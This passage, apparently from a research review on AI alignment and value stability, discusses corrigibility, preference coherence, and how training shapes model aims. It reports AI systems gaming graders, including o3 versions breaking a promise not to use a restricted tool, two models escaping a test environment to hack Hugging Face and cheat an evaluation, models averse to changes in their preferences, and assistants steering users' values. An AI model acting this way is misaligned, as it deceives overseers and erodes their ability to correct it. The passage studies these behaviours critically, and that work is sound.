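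The participants had probably never had to decide who gets a kidney, so they may have been forming a view for the first time. The results are therefore a good guide to what happens when developers train a system on people's first answers to unfamiliar moral questions, but not to how quickly settled values change.

### Which target needs which kind of stability

A system that aims at what people value now needs those values to last from when it learns them until it acts. That condition is easy to meet when the system is booking next week's train but hard when it is managing a pension. Engineers can shorten the interval by having the system ask people more often. But each new answer may reflect the system's own influence, so the values must also be stable under that influence.

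Many researchers want AI systems to adapt as people's values change. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a common idea in recent work, that alignment should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* gives the example of growing concern for the environment. A system should reflect this concern in its decisions, even if its designers never planned for it. The paper also recommends having several AI agents represent different people and negotiate when their values conflict.

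This target allows values to change, but they have to change slowly or regularly enough for the system to keep up, and they have to resist the system's influence. A system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep that goal unchanged, but this doesn't protect people's values here, because a system that aims at "whatever people value" can change what people value without changing its goal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards wants that suit its own objectives and then serves those wants. Designers could try to subtract the AI's influence, but nobody knows what someone who has used an assistant every day for five years would have valued without it.

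**Idealised values** need to be stable only under reflection. In principle, everyday influence doesn't change them, because what a woman would value with full information doesn't depend on what her assistant told her this morning. But nobody can observe these values, so designers have to estimate them from what she says and does, and the assistant can influence both. The estimate is also only as stable as reflection itself, which may not lead to a single answer. Carroll and colleagues treat coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward, and Derek's case shows how a system could change the actual person for the worse by serving even the correct values.

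**A fair process.** Designers could limit how a system may change people without choosing where they should end up. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should increase people's well-being, but only in ways that respect several constraints. One is coherence among a person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. They give the example of someone who takes on more work to support a family until the work starts to harm the family. The constraint keeps total conflict below a limit:

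Σ γᵗD_t ≤ ε

D_t is the conflict between the layers at step t, γ sets the weight of later conflict, and ε is the amount of conflict designers will tolerate. Measures of disagreement can provide D_t, but somebody has to choose ε. The formula doesn't specify which layer should change, so an assistant could satisfy it by getting the parent to care less about the family. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs.

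Another of their constraints requires that the person would endorse the whole course of events at the end. It has the same weakness as final reward. The scheme that got the woman to take the post abroad would pass, because she was grateful for it. The man's Saturdays on his phone would pass too, if he is glad of them. A fair process lets values change freely, but its standard of fairness has to last, or at least change only in ways the standard itself allows. People also have to keep that standard out of the system's reach.

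Kanwal and Tran distinguish what a system does from how its designers present it. An assistant might recommend a job because it suits the user, while the screen shows the recommendation in large type with a button to accept it and none to compare alternatives. Limits on the assistant's advice would not address the screen's influence on the user's choice.

**Instructions and shared norms.** A system could follow orders or public rules without any theory of what people value. Change can still cause problems, as in a case Carroll and colleagues describe. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant needs a rule about whether a later instruction cancels an earlier one that was meant to prevent it. Alice could settle this in advance, for example by requiring a day's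 delay before she can withdraw the first instruction. The rule about instructions then has to be stable, but it is much simpler than her values.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) draws on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to suggest making AI systems more like tools for particular roles, guided by shared norms. A system in a hospital could follow the ethics of the health professions, which differ somewhat between nurses and doctors but share principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. A nurse's tastes and moods can change without altering these norms. But the norms have to last across the many situations that arise in a hospital, and people have to agree on how to change them. Li also describes a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States preferred different rules for AI than developers did. A norm can therefore be stable because the people who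 object to it have no say.

One advantage of norms is that people usually change them in public. When a hospital revises its consent policy, the change has a date, a document and someone responsible, and staff can compare the old version with the new one. There is no such record when a user's priorities shift. However, norms are better suited to preventing harm than to guiding personal decisions. They can forbid an assistant to hide letters from the woman with the adopted child, but they can't determine whether she should go abroad.

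### Whether correction can replace a fixed target

Designers may not need to specify the right values at the outset if people can keep correcting the system. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it, modify it or shut it down. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) argues that it is hard to give machines human ethics directly because human values are often unspoken, depend on context and change. It proposes that a system's only goal should be to empower a designated person to guide and correct it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also offers correction as an alternative to specifying all of human morality.

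This would solve a large part of the problem. A woman of forty-five could tell her assistant that she no longer wants what she wanted at twenty-five, and it would not resist. Nobody would need to predict the change, and designers who chose badly among the eight notions could choose again.

Corrigibility is hard to build because a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal: it would then stop pursuing the original. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to remove that reason. The system chooses its next action by the reward it predicts it would earn if it could prevent updates without giving up any reward, so actually preventing them gains it nothing. This produced corrigible behaviour in simple simulated worlds and in language models given the idea in their prompt.

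But a system can accept every correction and still influence the people who make them. Suppose the man with the free Saturdays can change his assistant's plans whenever he likes, and it always obeys. Before the first Saturday, he would have told it to leave the game alone. By the third, he no longer wants to, because of the assistant's influence.

Hudson's method offers some protection. If the prospect of an update has no effect on the system's choices, the system has no reason to talk people out of making one. The system also looks only one step ahead, so it would not try to persuade people for the sake of a later reward. It could still influence them as a side effect of seeking an immediate reward, for example by giving a flattering reply that a user rates highly.

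A system whose goal is to empower the person correcting it would have a reason to protect that person's judgement. It might point out that she has approved its last forty suggestions without reading them, or show her what she wrote about the same question a year ago. To do this well, it has to distinguish between helping her to judge for herself and steering her judgement. This again raises the question of which influence is legitimate, but the question is narrower because designers would need a workable idea only of what makes someone a competent judge of the system, and could leave out most of her other values.

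Correction therefore needs less stability than the other targets do. People's values can change, as long as using the system doesn't weaken their ability to notice problems or their willingness to object. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* explicitly makes a similar assumption. Its proof that a system can be both corrigible and beneficial assumes that people stay reasonably vigilant, which is harder for someone who has relied on a system for years than for an engineer who tests it for a week.

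Who does the correcting also matters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. According to the paper, building a system that defers to legitimate authority and still refuses misuse is an unsolved problem. If an assistant started including the cracks in the surveyor's reports, his employer might "correct" it, and a submissive assistant would leave the cracks out again.

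When a system may have influenced the people who correct it, the best protection is to involve people it has not influenced. The man's sister, who doesn't use the assistant, would soon notice that he had stopped walking. Developers could ask people who have not used a system to review samples of its conduct, and could compare users' current answers with those they gave before they started using it. But outsiders can also object to good changes. The woman's friends from her travelling days might have said that something was wrong when she adopted a child. Their objection would have been a reason to ask how she came to want one, but not to make the assistant act on her old values. People whom a system has not influenced are also becoming harder to find.

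## Whether values trained into an AI system would hold its behaviour steady

A system may win over the people who are supposed to correct it, which gives designers a reason to want good values in the system itself. An assistant that valued honesty would mention the cracks in the surveyor's report even if he and his employer had both stopped caring about them. But this would work as control only if the assistant's values lasted and governed what it did. General moral values correlate with particular acts at no more than about .3, so human values often don't govern what people do. A machine with human-like values might therefore be no more reliable than the surveyor, who leaves out the cracks even though he believes in honesty.

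### From people to machines

This inference is weaker than it looks because the correlation of .3 concerns differences between people, whereas a developer wants to know how often one model acts on a value.

The causes of human lapses may not apply to a model either. The surveyor fears for his job, and the seminary students who walked past the groaning man were late. A model doesn't need an income or get tired. But it can fail to detect that a value is at stake, and if its training rewarded finishing tasks, an unfinished task may affect it much as a deadline affects a person.

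Developers can also do things with a model that nobody can do with a person. They can train it on thousands of tempting situations. They can put identical copies in the same situation with one detail changed, to see what difference it makes. A psychologist can't do this with a student, who can pass the man for the first time only once, either late or early. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity while it chooses.

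Copying has a drawback, however. Ten thousand surveyors have different weaknesses, and an honest one may report a dishonest one. If a single model drafts all their reports, whatever makes it lapse in one office will make it lapse in the others. If it lapsed in one report in a thousand, a million reports a day would include a thousand false ones. A model also lacks some of the things that keep people's conduct steady when their values fail to, such as a family, old colleagues and a local reputation. It deals with strangers all day, and some of them try to persuade it to abandon its values.

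The evidence about people therefore can't settle what models will do, and researchers have to test the models themselves.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which represents how much its utility wavers. The probability of choosing x over y is

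P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the difference between the two averages, divided by the square root of the sum of the variances, into a probability. If the parrot has an average of 1, the property right has an average of 0 and both variances are 1, the model is expected to choose the parrot about 76% of the time.

The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Simple programs could also predict the utilities from the models' internal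 activity, and did so better for larger models.

Preferences can be consistent without being good. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. The researchers note that this does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. But if a more capable model did resist, that would help preserve its bad values as well as its good ones.

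*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries but allowed GPT-4o to answer that it had no preference. GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. One explanation is that GPT-4o has slight leanings that show only when it must choose. Another is that it has learned to give the neutral answer to questions of this kind, whatever it would do in practice. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to what the model would do when it had other options.

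The same team gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of answers across 15 countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A second test used job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated which they preferred. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed the results a lot on some dimensions, particularly long-term against short-term thinking, but hardly at all on acceptance of unequal power. Ratings also changed when the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues think these roles should make no difference, but that is debatable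 because a coach may admire a letter that a manager would reject.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it will appear indifferent when Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which hides the order effect. Averaging is a sensible way to find an underlying ranking, but a user asks a question in only one order. A model can therefore have coherent preferences on average and still give answers that depend on how someone asks. Coherence is also different from stability over time, across situations, under influence or on reflection, and a model could have any of these without the others.

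Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies. If the trend towards more coherent preferences in larger models has continued, current models' preferences are more coherent, but the trend does not show whether their answers depend less on how questions are presented.

### Paraphrase, language and role

Rewording a request also affects how models judge the values in a text. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several models scored texts from −10 to 10 for how strongly each text supported or opposed each of Schwartz's values. Rewording the request changed a score by 3.6 points on average. The models also often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value. When they compared texts with one another instead of scoring them separately, rewording had a smaller effect (2.3 points) and the results agreed better with human judgements.

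This matters for training values into models, though it does not measure the models' own values. Developers often use one model to grade another, and if how the grader scores honesty depends on the wording of its instructions, the trained model will learn something slightly different from what its developers wanted.

The values a model expresses can also depend on the language used. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models represented the cultures of different countries as much more alike than they are, and close to the middle on nearly every dimension. Using a country's own language usually brought the answers closer to that country's values. An assistant might therefore express different priorities to a bilingual user depending on which language she writes in.

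When Khan and colleagues used a standard prompt to ask models to answer as someone from a particular country, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as answers from different countries differed from one another. A prompt optimised with examples reduced this to about twice as much. A fuller description may help. When Kim and colleagues steered the model Phi-4 with profiles of people's values, its accuracy at predicting survey answers on one attribute, religion, rose from 44.5% to 57.4%.

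A model that changes roles doesn't necessarily have unstable values, just as an actor who plays a murderer doesn't become more dangerous. Control depends on whether a model playing a ruthless negotiator, for example, will still refuse to forge a document. We can't find that out from a questionnaire about cultural values.

### Training that changes what a model pursues

Developers usually improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards good results. They want the model to learn to do the tasks well, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the developers can't tell which aim the model has by watching it succeed.

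Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its training and trained two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then reached a point where it could not finish its task without the tool.

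| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that ignored both authorities would show no difference, and one that followed the leadership would show a negative difference. The later version mostly followed the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's summary of the study, describes a similar result in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

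The invented documents may have affected behaviour in other ways, such as by making the model focus more on honesty in general. Both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises after reading the documents than that version had before. But this effect would apply to both copies, and the difference between them grew a great deal. In 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use, while their response to other authorities changed little. As a check, the team trained three other models to please the user, the grader and the leadership, one each. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

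This is good evidence that continued training can change what a model pursues, but it comes from one training run. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training may not fix the problem, because it might only teach a model what graders reward in that setting. They also point to newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. During its training, a monitor of its internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the sampled attempts. Awareness alone is weak evidence that a model wants to please the grader, since a student can know that an exam has an examiner and still care about the subject.

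The o3 result also illustrates the difference between stable values and steady behaviour, which the plan to instil values treats as the same thing. A model that always pursued its grader's approval would have a stable aim, but its honesty would disappear whenever the grader stopped rewarding it. The surveyor's conduct changed in much the same way when his employer began to punish honest reports. Stable values keep behaviour steady only if the person or model values that behaviour itself, or something that always requires it.

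A model's aims might also shift after training, during use. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. They warn that gradual drift is hard to detect because its effects on behaviour can be subtle. A system that kept learning after release could drift further. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that the aims of advanced AI may well change fundamentally during its lifetime, and that developers would then have to design whatever guides those changes. Even if the wording of an aim stayed the same, the system might come to understand it differently. It might refine its idea of honesty in a way its developers would welcome, as Clara did when she came to see misleading silences as dishonest, or it might decide that honesty applies only to written statements.

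### Instilled values and ranked human control

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies heavily on honesty, care and good judgement. It assumes that values learned in some situations will carry over to new ones and withstand users' arguments against them. It also assumes that training produces the values themselves rather than an ability to display them to a grader.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, described as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", and it ranks human control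 above the model's autonomy. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026).

Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) describes an incident that shows why a developer might want such a rule. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. A model that reliably preferred failing the evaluation to breaking the rules would not have done this.

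Because Microsoft's approach ranks control first, it does not need a model to hold a rich set of values steady in every unfamiliar case, as long as the model defers when someone stops or corrects it. Deference is also easier to test than wisdom, because an observer can usually tell whether a model stopped when told to. But training has to instil deference too, and later training could weaken it. The promise experiment is close to a direct test of the rule about failing tasks, and the later version of o3 usually failed that test when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing. If Microsoft's graders reward finished tasks more reliably than they punish broken rules, its models may learn to work around the code.

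Both companies put human control above the model's own judgement when the two conflict, so they differ less than this contrast suggests. They differ more about what should guide the model when nobody is giving orders or watching. Anthropic hopes that good values will guide it then. To the extent that Microsoft relies on control, it depends on people noticing in time that they need to use it, and on the right people being in charge. Neither document is evidence of how models behave, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication.

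### Which concept of values fits a model

Whether a model has the values its developers intended depends partly on which concept of values one applies. In the promise experiment, the later version of o3 promised not to use the tool, so honesty was among its stated principles, but the expected reward largely caused its behaviour. Its values could also mean what it would endorse after careful thought.

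For control, the causal concept has to come first, because a principle that doesn't affect behaviour protects nobody. Højmark and colleagues' method suits this concept, and developers could use it to test honesty by varying how much the model loses by being honest and checking whether it remains so. They would also need to vary the wording, language and role, because honesty that appears in only one format is a poor basis for trust.

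Stated principles are weaker evidence about a model than about a person. People sometimes say what an interviewer wants to hear, but training can directly reward a model for doing so. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that answer, so its stated loyalty to users is a way of pleasing the grader. Published principles are still useful because they tell outsiders what a developer promised, which gives them something to check.

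It is harder to establish what a model would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues came close to testing this when they had models evaluate futures with reversed preferences, but they recorded only the models' immediate answers. Longer reflection might not help if training had also shaped the standards the model uses to reflect, as the scheme with the job offer shaped the woman's. The model's approval of its own values would then be weak evidence that the values were good or that the model would act on them.
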